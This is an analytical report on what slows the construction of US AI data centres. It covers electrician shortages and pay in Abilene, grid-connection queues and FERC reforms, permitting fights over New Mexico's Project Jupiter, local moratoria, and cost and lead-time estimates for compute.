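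Other delays are hard to attribute to a shortage of workers. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open within two years. Martucci lists missing equipment and public opposition as obstacles alongside labour.

### Abilene

Abilene, a small city in west Texas, is an example of a very large data centre site arriving in a small labour market. Scotty Wristen, a master electrician there, told CNBC in late 2026 that data centres "pay at least triple what I can pay" and that he knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in one day. Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, quotes the interview in an article defending data centres. Wristen is the only source for both claims, and the second is about another company.

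Wristen had given more detail in a Texas Tribune report that KSAT carried in April. He paid $20 an hour, and the data centre paid $35 plus overtime and a daily living allowance. By then he had lost five workers, some of whom he had employed for five or eight years. The hourly rate was 75% higher, not triple, but both accounts can be right once overtime is included. A 40-hour week at $20 pays $800, while a 60-hour week at $35, with time and a half after 40 hours, pays $2,450, about three times as much before the allowance.

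The comparison also depends on how low pay in Abilene was before. Wristen's $20 was a third below the national median for electricians, while the data centre's $35 was about 15% above it. Elsewhere the gaps are smaller. The jobs site Indeed found that hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centres paid 42% more than similar jobs in other fields, according to PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026). The Columbia Gorge News cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found pay rises of 25% to 30% for tradespeople who moved to data-centre work.

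Much of the burden fell on other people in Abilene. Gene Lantrip, a local builder, told the Tribune that his houses took two months longer to finish. Average rent rose nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month, according to Texas Public Radio, and more than 100 incoming students at one university had nowhere to live. The city was already short of housing, so the campus is not the only cause, but thousands of arriving workers added to demand while crews who might have built more houses were working on the campus.

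Abilene is weak evidence that labour limits compute, because the data centre got its workers and construction continued. It does support the narrower claim that developers can push much of the cost of scarce labour onto housebuilders and tenants. Developers still bear some of that cost, because higher rents mean larger living allowances. They also face angry residents who vote, and Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for a statewide moratorium on data centres.

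### Supply elasticity

Whether there are enough electricians depends on how much developers will pay and how long they can wait. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the amount of work electricians offer rises when their pay rises by 1%. It is separate from σ, which measures how easily a builder can do without electricians.

Suppose a site employs 1,000 electricians at $30 an hour and wants 100 more. If the elasticity is 0.5, hiring 10% more electricians means raising pay by 20%, to $36. The site will usually have to pay its existing electricians the new rate too, or they will leave for somewhere that does. Its wage bill then rises from $30,000 to $39,600 an hour, so each new electrician earns $36 an hour but adds $96 an hour to the wage bill.

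| Elasticity of supply | Hourly pay needed for 10% more electricians | Cost of each extra electrician's hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $42.00 | $162.00 |
| 0.5 | $36.00 | $96.00 |
| 1 | $33.00 | $63.00 |
| 2 | $31.50 | $46.50 |

The marginal cost of labour can therefore be far above the wage. If the elasticity of labour supply is near zero, raising wages brings in almost no extra workers, and construction is delayed.

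A single site can recruit from the whole country, so it faces an elastic supply of workers. The Abilene campus could fill its jobs by paying slightly more than the national median. Supply is much less elastic for all the sites together, because they draw on the workers in the same 821,000 jobs. When sites bid against each other, part of the extra pay only moves electricians from one data centre to another.

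In the year to October, national construction employment rose 1.5% while construction pay rose 1.6 percentage points faster than pay elsewhere, which gives a crude elasticity estimate of about 1. The true response is probably stronger, because retirements and tighter immigration enforcement were shrinking the workforce at the same time.

### How fast supply can respond

Overtime is the fastest response to a labour shortage. Moving a crew from 40 to 60 hours a week gives 50% more hours for 75% more pay at time and a half, although tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. The gain is one-time, because a crew already working 60 hours can add few more.

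Moving workers takes weeks or months. Microsoft has electricians commuting from 75 miles away or relocating temporarily. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences, which saves them from repeating tests but leaves their home states with fewer electricians. Weak demand for other construction also helps. Reynolds reports that spending on ordinary offices has fallen 38% since January 2020, and Iacobacci says the soft housing market has helped ease the pressure.

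Builders can also get more done with the electricians they have. On the panel that Reynolds describes, an Amazon Web Services manager favoured assembling electrical equipment in factories, where crews repeat the same job in controlled conditions and don't crowd the building site.

Training new electricians takes longer. Apprentices typically get 2,000 hours of paid training a year, and someone who starts in late 2026 will qualify around 2031. They are useful well before that. Wristen hires school leavers and describes "four or five months of hell", with mistakes that waste time and money, before they settle in. But each apprentice takes up an experienced electrician's time, and about a fifth of electricians are over 55. *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the country needs 140,000 more tradespeople by 2030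 and that apprenticeships must expand by 50%, with more instructors to match.

Technology companies are also spending millions on training. A short course can train helpers to carry and prepare materials so that electricians don't have to, but a licence still requires years of supervised work. Office workers displaced by AI would need the same years of training, starting on apprentice pay, so they would do little to relieve a shortage this decade. Recruits may also be hard to find. Dozens of students visited Wristen's sites with their teachers, and none came back for a job.

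The need for electricians looks manageable over a decade, but it would be hard to meet if it doubled every year. Ten one-gigawatt campuses at peak construction, with 4,000 electricians each, would employ about 5% of the country's electricians. Training that many over four years would take about 10,000 extra entrants a year, on top of the 72,700 annual openings the Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects. Data-centre spending has nearly doubled in a year. If the need for electricians also doubled each year, their share of the workforce would rise from 5% to 20% within two years, before a new apprentice was halfway through training. Growth could continue at that pace only if builders used far fewer electricians per megawatt or drew them from other work on a much larger scale than in Abilene.

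## How long do permits, grid connections and local approval take?

Electricians can work overtime, but a campus can't start running without a grid connection or air permit. These depend on engineers and officials, and in the United States the slowest of these can take longer than constructing the building.

### From request to switch-on

American grid operators, which run the high-voltage network, all connect new projects in roughly the same way. The steps below follow *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) and *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's yearly count of connection requests.

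1. The developer asks for a connection at a particular place and joins the queue.
2. In the impact study, engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that it would overload.
3. The grid operator quotes a price for the upgrades that would prevent the overloads. The developer accepts or withdraws, and almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
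4. If the developer stays, engineers work out the physical connection and quote for that too.
5. The two sides sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that settles who pays for what and how the project may operate.
6. The utility builds the upgrades, and the project starts up.

Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will go through. Suppose project A needs a new $40 million transformer. The operator adds the transformer to its model, so when engineers study project B, at the same substation, they find plenty of spare capacity and quote B almost nothing. If A then withdraws, nobody builds the transformer and the engineers have to study B again. B may now have to pay the whole $40 million. If B withdraws too, the study for project C is also out of date. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million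 to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

Late withdrawals do the most damage because by then more projects have been planned around the one that leaves. They are also common. Rand and colleagues found that 36% of the interconnection agreements signed between 2000 and 2021 had ended in withdrawal by the end of 2024.

### Why a free queue fills up

Regulators designed the grid connection queue in the early 2000s, when the grid had spare capacity and they mainly worried that utilities would favour their own power plants. They chose a first-come, first-served rule and made joining almost free, which seemed simple and fair.

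When a place in the grid connection queue is free, developers have reason to apply even for projects they will probably never build. If a developer wants to build one plant, has five possible sites, and can learn which has a cheap connection only from the connection study, it makes sense to apply for all five and later drop four. Those four requests take up engineers' time and can force restudies of the projects behind them. As the wait grows, developers have reason to apply even earlier, before finding a customer or a lender, which makes the queue longer still. According to Works in Progress, developers eventually withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000.

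The obvious remedy is to charge for a place in the queue, and regulators have moved in that direction. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, approved Order 2023, which requires grid operators to study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal affects fewer results. Operators must also demand larger deposits and proof of control over the land, and penalise late withdrawals. California's queue shrank from 363 gigawatts in 2023 to 182 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). PJM, the largest American grid operator, whose territory runs from New Jersey to Chicago, made old applicants reapply under its new rules and removed 353 projects that didn't.

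Works in Progress argues that these reforms don't fix the basic fault, which is that valuable projects still wait behind trivial ones, and proposes auctioning places in a fast lane. Bids would reflect things developers know that no scoring system can capture, such as whether neighbours oppose a project. The proposal is reasonable, but the magazine's claim that the backlog "has only grown" is out of date. Berkeley Lab's count fell from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

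### How long power plants wait

The table gives the median time from request to operation for power plants, by the year they started operating. The 2005 and 2023 figures come from Works in Progress, the 2008, 2015 and 2024 figures from Rand and colleagues, and the last two from *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a data firm that collects the figures for Berkeley Lab.

| Plants that started operating in | Median wait |
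|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months |
| 2008 | 22 months |
| 2015 | 36 months |
| 2023 | 55 months |
| 2024 | 55 months |
| 2025 | 66 months (5.5 years) |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months (4.8 years) |

The wait fell in 2026 but remained above its 2024 level. Half a year of data is weak evidence that waits have begun to shorten, and the 2024 figure may be too low, because 55% of that year's sample came from Texas, where connections are quicker. A plant that opened in 2026 also joined the queue around 2021, before the reforms existed. The long median wait in 2025 could even be a result of progress, since an operator that clears its oldest requests records many long waits at once.

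Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the grid connection queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. This suggests the studies now expose weak projects earlier. Four large grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025, though the median wait for an agreement was still well over three years.

Faster studies can shorten only part of the wait. For plants completed in 2024, Rand and colleagues put the median time between connection agreement and operation at 35 months, up from 11 months in 2007, though they had dates for only about a quarter of plants. That leaves about 20 months of the 55-month total for the studies, so cutting them to three months would still leave a wait of about 38 months. The remaining time goes on building lines, obtaining permits, buying equipment and finding customers for the power.

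### How long data centres wait

These medians don't cover data centres, because large consumers join a separate queue, often at the local utility, that Berkeley Lab doesn't count. The best guide to their wait is the contractors' association's range of 24 to more than 60 months for utility coordination and construction.

The queue of electricity consumers waiting to connect is also inflated. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were asking to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Nobody expects all of them to be built, so the figure is a poor forecast of demand, but it indicates how much sorting engineers have to do before they can get to the serious requests.

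Although power plants and data centres wait in separate queues for grid connections, delays to power plants can also delay data centres, because a utility can't promise electricity it can't supply. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres, and in 2025 it failed to buy all the future generating capacity it thought it would need.

### Federal attempts to speed up large connections

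Until recently, federal rules on grid connections dealt mainly with power plants, while states supervised the connection of large consumers and treated a data centre much like a factory. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for very big consumers, which the industry calls large loads. FERC said one question was whether grid operators could finish connection studies within 60 days for customers who agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was short of power.

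By April 2026 FERC had told PJM to write clear rules for consumers next to power plants, and had approved a scheme for very large loads at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States (FERC, *Order Regarding Intent to Act*, 2026). On 18 June it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. The orders cover new customers of 50 megawatts or more, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. FERC wants studies that take 60 to 90 days, payments that rise as a project advances, and temporary service for customers whose upgrades aren't finished.

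Wilson and Li expect shorter queues in the long run but little immediate effect, and the operators' replies support this. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November PJM proposed a single one-year study for large consumers and power plants together. PJM told FERC that the process "should be twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. But PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027. A data centre that applied then would get its results around the end of 2028, and if its upgrades took two more years, it would open around the end of 2030.

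Apart from the Southwest Power Pool's scheme, these faster studies were still proposals in early December 2026, so the rules for large consumers have changed faster than their waiting times. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) adds that the studies don't amount to a national standard, because the regions differ on costs, when operators may cut a customer's supply, and whether a customer must bring its own generation.

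Limits on federal authority also slow efforts to connect large electricity users faster. In October FERC approved PJM's plan for a register of these users but rejected a companion plan to connect them sooner if they accepted power cuts before grid emergencies. FERC found that the second plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates", according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

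### Zoning, air and environmental permits

Local officials decide on zoning by judging whether a project suits its location, and they can weigh noise, traffic, water and the views of people who attend the hearing. The vote can take minutes, and a refusal can end a project. In Cochise County, Arizona, planning commissioners were due to vote on 9 December 2026 on Colossus 3, a campus for which SpaceX has requested 6 gigawatts. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had already announced its name and construction timeline. A majority would let the project proceed unless the county's elected supervisors intervened. KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) notes that the state's utility regulator must also approve the power contracts, and that environmental, water and geological agencies each have their own reviews.

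State agencies usually decide air permits, under federal law. For the largest sources of pollution, the Clean Air Act requires the best available controls and an analysis, usually a computer model, showing that the surrounding air will stay within federal limits. The agency has a year to decide once the application is complete, so a developer who changes the design or leaves out data can lose months without the agency missing its deadline.

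When a federal agency must decide whether to approve a project, the National Environmental Policy Act requires it to study the environmental effects first, though it may still approve a harmful project. A data centre on private land may need no review, even if the interstate gas pipeline that feeds it does. In 2023 Congress set time limits, generally one year for a shorter review and two for a full one. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects that its decision makes possible.

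Federal agencies have since tried to shorten reviews further. In 2025 the EPA issued guidance on starting some building work before getting an air permit. In October 2026 FERC proposed to stop routinely requiring computer models of air pollution from gas-pipeline compressor stations, although developers would still have to disclose emissions and comply with the Clean Air Act. Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* traces that proposal to the 2023 law and the *Seven County* ruling. The FERC proposal can't yet have shortened any review, and none of these measures binds a county board or a state landowner.

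### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, needs nearly all of these approvals. The 1,400-acre campus would run AI systems for OpenAI, with Oracle as the main tenant. The developers have spoken of investing up to $165 billion, and county commissioners approved industrial revenue bonds for that amount in September 2025. The developers plan to generate 2.45 gigawatts of power on site, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. But they would use fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction, and these need a pipeline and an air permit.

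The pipeline, called Green Chile, would run nearly 18 miles and cross land that the state holds in trust. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected commissioner who manages that land, refused the route in March 2026 and again on 15 July. Stan (2026) reports in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that she found "no significant benefits for state lands" and called the burden on the state's water and natural resources "extreme". On 14 August, one day before the pipeline was due to enter service, its owner told federal regulators that the new start date was 1 February 2027.

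Her refusal may not be final. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company with FERC's approval for a pipeline can take the state-owned land it needs if it pays for it. The federal decision therefore matters more than the state's. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has called FERC's review "inadequate". Attorneys general from 12 other states want FERC to approve the pipeline. According to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*, they cite a finding by FERC's staff that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and they argue that the data centre and its power plant lie outside FERC's authority. *Seven County* addressed that question, and the ruling favours them.

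The air permit has run into more trouble. The state's Environment Department had until 23 November to decide, with a hearing due to start on 14 September. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the case while it considered a petition from New Energy Economy, an advocacy group, which argued that a hearing was premature while the pipeline still lacked approval, according to KANW's *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (2026). Opponents therefore objected both that FERC was judging the pipeline without the power plant and that the state was judging the power plant before the pipeline. Each objection is reasonable on its own, but a developer who has to satisfy both can find that each approval waits for the other.

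The court dismissed the challenges on 17 September without giving reasons, and the case resumed. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* that by then the hearing officer had recused himself and the department had not replaced him. The department later set a hearing for 7 December. In October Oracle changed the design of the power plant, and on 3 November the developers joined the state in asking to cancel the hearing. According to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), the department said it could not estimate how long its review would take. The developers also waived the November deadline, so it passed without a decision.

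Oracle says the new design cuts emissions by about 35%. The plant would run only 1,600 of its 2,462 megawatts of fuel cells, which is also 35% less, so the cut seems to come from running fewer cells at once rather than from cleaner cells. It would last only as long as the permit limited the plant to 1,600 megawatts. Opponents also distrust the emissions data, because the manufacturer tested one 65-kilowatt cell and multiplied the result by 37,800. Scaling up from a small unit is a normal way to estimate emissions, but any error in the test is multiplied too. The department has a real question to answer, and that takes time whether or not anyone wants to obstruct the project.

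In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside Oracle's control may excuse it from part of a contract. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that the notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening. Oracle also said the project "remains on our planned schedule", which is compatible with the notice because a pipeline that opens in February 2027 would still be in time for 2028.

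The air permit is the greater threat to that date. In October, work on the power plant had not begun because the developers were waiting for the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In November, the finished buildings on the campus still had no power. By then, further progress depended on a regulator's approval rather than on money or labour.

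### Refusal

The delays described so far will probably end in approval, but some communities want to refuse data centres outright. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to halt new large data-centre projects by executive order on her first day in office, until the state adopts rules for them. Legislators are drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, and a few want a permanent ban. Four local moratoria are already in force, in Santa Fe and in Socorro, Sierra and Grant counties, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

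Project Jupiter is already under construction, so a pause on new projects may not affect it directly. However, Haaland will have a say in who leads the Environment Department, which decides on the air permit.

Residents' objections are mostly specific. Nathan Small, a state representative who backed Project Jupiter early on, now supports a moratorium after hearing from constituents about electricity prices and water. Southern New Mexico is short of water, and an environmental group went to court over an emergency well that the state had approved for the construction site without a public hearing. The court rejected that challenge too. Bowling reports projections that the power plant would release as much greenhouse gas each year as the state's largest cities combined. The scale is plausible, since burning the 400 million cubic feet of gas that the pipeline could carry each day would produce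 about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

People also complain about how officials made the decisions. Many of the officials signed nondisclosure agreements with the developers. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, has sued the county, claiming that it broke the state's open-meetings law when it approved the bonds. The center's report on the project went offline for weeks after the developers' lawyer threatened legal action, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026).

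The developers say the area has plenty of water for the campus, though Burnett (2026), in *Worries over water*, found some local people sceptical. They replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators in the first design with fuel cells. Because the campus would make its own electricity, it would put less strain on other customers' bills than a data centre that draws on the grid, but generating power on site also creates the pollution. Oracle says the critical report came from groups that are suing the project and repeats their allegations, while the air permit is going through a public process in which everyone can be heard. The lawyer who made the threats says the report contains false statements about her and her firm.

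The developers' strongest complaint is about uncertainty. When the Supreme Court halted the air-permit case, they warned that a long pause could make the November deadline impossible to meet. Mariel Nanasi, who runs New Energy Economy, replied that a developer "cannot manufacture an emergency" and then use it to limit public participation. She has a point, since the developers chose to put up the buildings before they had permission for the power plant. But a company that waited for every approval before starting work would add years to its schedule while its competitors went ahead.

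Developers can do less about a refusal than about a delay. A company facing a queue for a grid connection can apply earlier, pay for upgrades or accept cuts in supply at peak times. It has no comparable options when a board opposes the project, and an official who took money for a vote would be committing a crime. The lawyer for a Phoenix neighbourhood group fighting a data centre over noise and zoning told KJZZ that the group wants more than compensation.

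Many refusals are really demands for better terms, so the difference isn't absolute. Haaland wants developers to protect the water supply, give New Mexicans priority for union jobs, and build renewable energy so that bills don't rise. The main bill in the legislature would make large data centres pay their own energy costs and provide benefits that the community can enforce. Crystal Brantley, a Republican senator, called that bill a starting point she could agree with. A company with billions at stake could meet most of these terms, and they would cost little compared with the chips. But it can't meet terms that don't exist yet, and one of the bill's sponsors thinks writing the rules could take 18 to 24 months. A moratorium of that length would have much the same effect as a ban for a developer who wants to build in 2027.

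Lawsuits are an uncertain remedy for developers facing a moratorium. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers can still argue that a particular moratorium exceeds a local government's powers or singles them out unfairly. Even if they win, the case may take much of the time the moratorium would have lasted.

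A project is also more likely to be stopped by a refusal if it needs more approvals. A campus that needs five approvals, each with a 90% chance, has about a 59% chance of getting them all. If opposition lowers each chance to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 33%. Real approvals aren't independent, since one new governor can influence several at once, but this example shows why a modest change in public mood could matter a great deal to developers.

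The shortage of electricians should ease as higher pay attracts recruits, but local opposition doesn't tend to ease in the same way, and may grow as each new campus affects more neighbours. In New Mexico, support for a statewide moratorium grew in less than half a year, mainly because of a single large project. When Micaela Lara Cadena and three other Democrats proposed the moratorium in July 2026, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September it was in Haaland's platform, and by December it had the backing of Small, an early supporter of Project Jupiter.

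Opposition can also fade. Lara Cadena worries that her colleagues will lose interest now that the elections are over. Some places want the jobs and tax revenue. Maine's legislature passed the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in one small town.

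## Is each extra unit of computing power getting costlier or slower to add?

Approvals have delayed Project Jupiter, but one campus is a tiny part of the world's compute. If gated inputs already limited compute as a whole, then across the industry each gigawatt would cost more, sites would take longer to open, companies would own chips they couldn't plug in, and compute would grow more slowly. All four can have other causes. Slower growth is the hardest to interpret, because a shortage of chips or money would also produce it.

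### The cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion is per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. Cooling and other equipment raise a site's total draw to around 1.3 times that, and Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt of total power closer to $30 billion. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Abilene works out at about $27 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a figure as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

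Loan documents allow a rough check on the $14 billion that isn't computer hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic's use. Together they have $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of server power, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, with individual sites ranging from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion. Since developers usually also put in some of their own money, $14 billion looks about right.

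Data centres are getting more expensive to build, and somewhat faster than other buildings. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* reports that the cost per watt of building a conventional air-cooled data centre rose 5.5% in 2025. The rise the year before was 9%, according to Global Construction Review, which adds that AI sites with liquid cooling cost 7% to 10% more. In the construction consultancy's survey, 60% of respondents expected AI data centres to become 5% to 15% more expensive to build in 2026, and 21% expected a larger rise. Turner & Townsend expects contractors' prices across all American construction to rise 4.25% in 2026, according to BD+C's *U.S. construction outlook softens as tariffs and labor pressures keep costs elevated*. Even a 15% rise in the cost of building data centres would add only $2.1 billion to the $44 billion, or about 5%.

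Tripling the pay of on-site workers would add about 8% to the total, as calculated earlier. Gated labour also includes the factory workers who make transformers and switchgear. If all gated labour made up $4 billion of the $44 billion total, an illustrative figure, tripling its pay would add $8 billion, or 18%.

Meanwhile the chips are improving. The computing performance that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, and the performance of leading AI supercomputers per watt has risen about 34% a year, according to Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, which cites work by Epoch AI and others. Combining the two rates gives a rough picture of what happens to the cost of compute over one year:

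1. Today a gigawatt of servers costs $44 billion and supplies one unit of compute.
2. A year later, a gigawatt of new servers supplies 1.34 units.
3. The chips for those 1.34 units cost about $27 billion, because each dollar buys 49% more.
4. If everything else has become 15% more expensive, it costs $16.1 billion, and the total is about $43 billion.
5. Each unit of compute therefore costs about $32 billion, 27% less than before.

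A unit of compute would become more expensive only if the cost of everything except computer hardware more than doubled in a single year. The 27% is approximate because the rates come from different datasets, but the margin is wide. For a buyer who can wait, the financial cost of each extra unit of compute is falling.

### The lead-time ladder

Waiting is the other part of the cost. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer waits for compute at different levels of spending:

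| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

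The last step, to a $300 billion order, is the hardest. It might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's processors, made only 1 to 2 million of the widely used H100 in 2024. Expanding an existing factory takes about two years, mostly because the Dutch company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. A new factory also needs builders and permits. TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, and federal environmental reviews in the 2010s took about four and a half years on average, although Epoch AI thought they would matter less in the current political climate. Human-gated tasks therefore affect the supply of chips as well as buildings.

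This ladder is the basis of Epoch AI's rule of one extra year per tenfold increase in compute, though Epoch AI said the effect might be as small as four months. Enough time has now passed for a first check of the forecast. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025. At that pace, it would have roughly tripled by late 2026, which under the rule would have put OpenAI about six months behind its earlier trend.

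Instead, growth sped up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, as of November 2026, compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. This doesn't refute the forecast, because spending can rise with prices, and a developer can also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. Anthropic, for example, now uses Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster that xAI built for itself. The forecast also concerned developers' total compute over many years, and the longest waits come at later stages of scaling. But the slowdown has not appeared in the early part of the forecast period.

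### Build times so far

Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt of total power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, which fits the ladder's middle steps. This measure makes building look faster than it is, because it starts when satellite pictures show land clearing or a local permit records the start of work. It leaves out the years spent looking for land, applying for rezoning and waiting in the utility's queue, as well as projects that never broke ground. Analysts who include the earlier stages find that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data centre.

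In November 2025 Epoch AI also forecast when five campuses would pass 1 gigawatt. Its record of each site's computing power, compiled around June 2026, shows how the builders did against those forecasts. The record measures computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Later record | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | 470,000 in early February; 690,000, or about 1.1 GW, by 23 March | up to 2 months |
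| Colossus 2 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | February | 560,000 in April; 1.1 million expected in July | up to 5 months |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March | 370,000 in February; 740,000 expected in mid-June | up to 3 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 760,000 in late May; 840,000 expected in August | up to 3 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July | 510,000 in May; 1 million expected in November | up to 4 months |

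The delays are approximate because the forecast was about power and the record is about chips. Still, all five campuses seem to have run late by months rather than years.

Construction may be getting faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, examined 138 projects scheduled to open in 2025, which made up 82% of that year's new American capacity. The median build took five months less than in earlier data, and the largest campuses went up as quickly as smaller ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, temporary structures and tighter control of suppliers. In 2025, Meta installed chips in climate-controlled tents while its permanent buildings were unfinished.

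The finding covers only projects that broke ground, so waits for permits and grid connections may have grown longer. The finding is still evidence against the ladder's assumption that a bigger site must take longer to build.

Delays on a building site tend to come during fitting out, when the electricians and pipefitters work. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling work took far longer. The full 50 megawatts were ready in about 10 or 11 months, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data-centre construction, and they consider even that pace very fast for the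 industry.

### Where the "half are cancelled" claim came from

In spring 2026 many news outlets reported that a third to a half of the American data centres planned for the year would be delayed or cancelled. The figure comes from the market-research firm Sightline Climate. On 24 February, Wang (2026) wrote in *Data center outlook* that 30% to 50% of the capacity announced for 2026 was "unlikely to come online before the end of the year". This is a forecast of delays and doesn't mention cancellation.

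Sightline counted 140 large projects worldwide with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Latitude Media. The other 11 gigawatts had no visible building work, and since a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, much of that capacity had little chance of opening by December, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Semafor reported that of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were delayed and another 10% quietly changed their dates.

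On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts, this time with about 12 gigawatts expected in the United States. Within days other outlets were overstating the forecast. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* carried a headline that nearly half of US data centres planned for 2026 were "canceled or delayed". The original forecast was that some of the projects announced worldwide would open late.

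Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the data as well as the headlines. Their satellite analysis suggests that two companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. A comparison with SynMax's count also supports their objection. Sightline estimated that 16 gigawatts was nearly triple what the world built in 2025, which implies a world total of less than 6 gigawatts that year, but SynMax counts about 11 gigawatts in the United States alone. Sightline seems to track a limited set of large, publicly announced projects, which probably slip more often than the rest.

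Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "planned". Anyone can announce a data centre, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a Texas project whose first phase was due in early 2026 even though it still needed a customer and a developer. They treat a project as serious once it has at least two of three things: control of the land, a definite source of power and approved permits.

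| Source | What it counts as planned | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | 140 large announced projects worldwide | 30–50% of capacity will miss 2026 |
| SynMax, April 2026 | nearly 600 projects that claimed a 2026 opening, over 30 GW | about 200 projects and 10 GW are likely |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | North American projects likely to be built | forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and by under 5% for rented ones, over six months |

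SynMax's numbers imply that two-thirds of the claimed capacity would not open in 2026, which is worse than the headline figure. Knuhtsen and colleagues find almost no change. Both can be right, because a forecaster who leaves out doubtful projects from the start has few to remove later. The 1% figure is a good sign that the biggest companies are keeping to schedule, but it is poor evidence that human gates are harmless, because projects that fail to get land, power or permits never enter the forecast.

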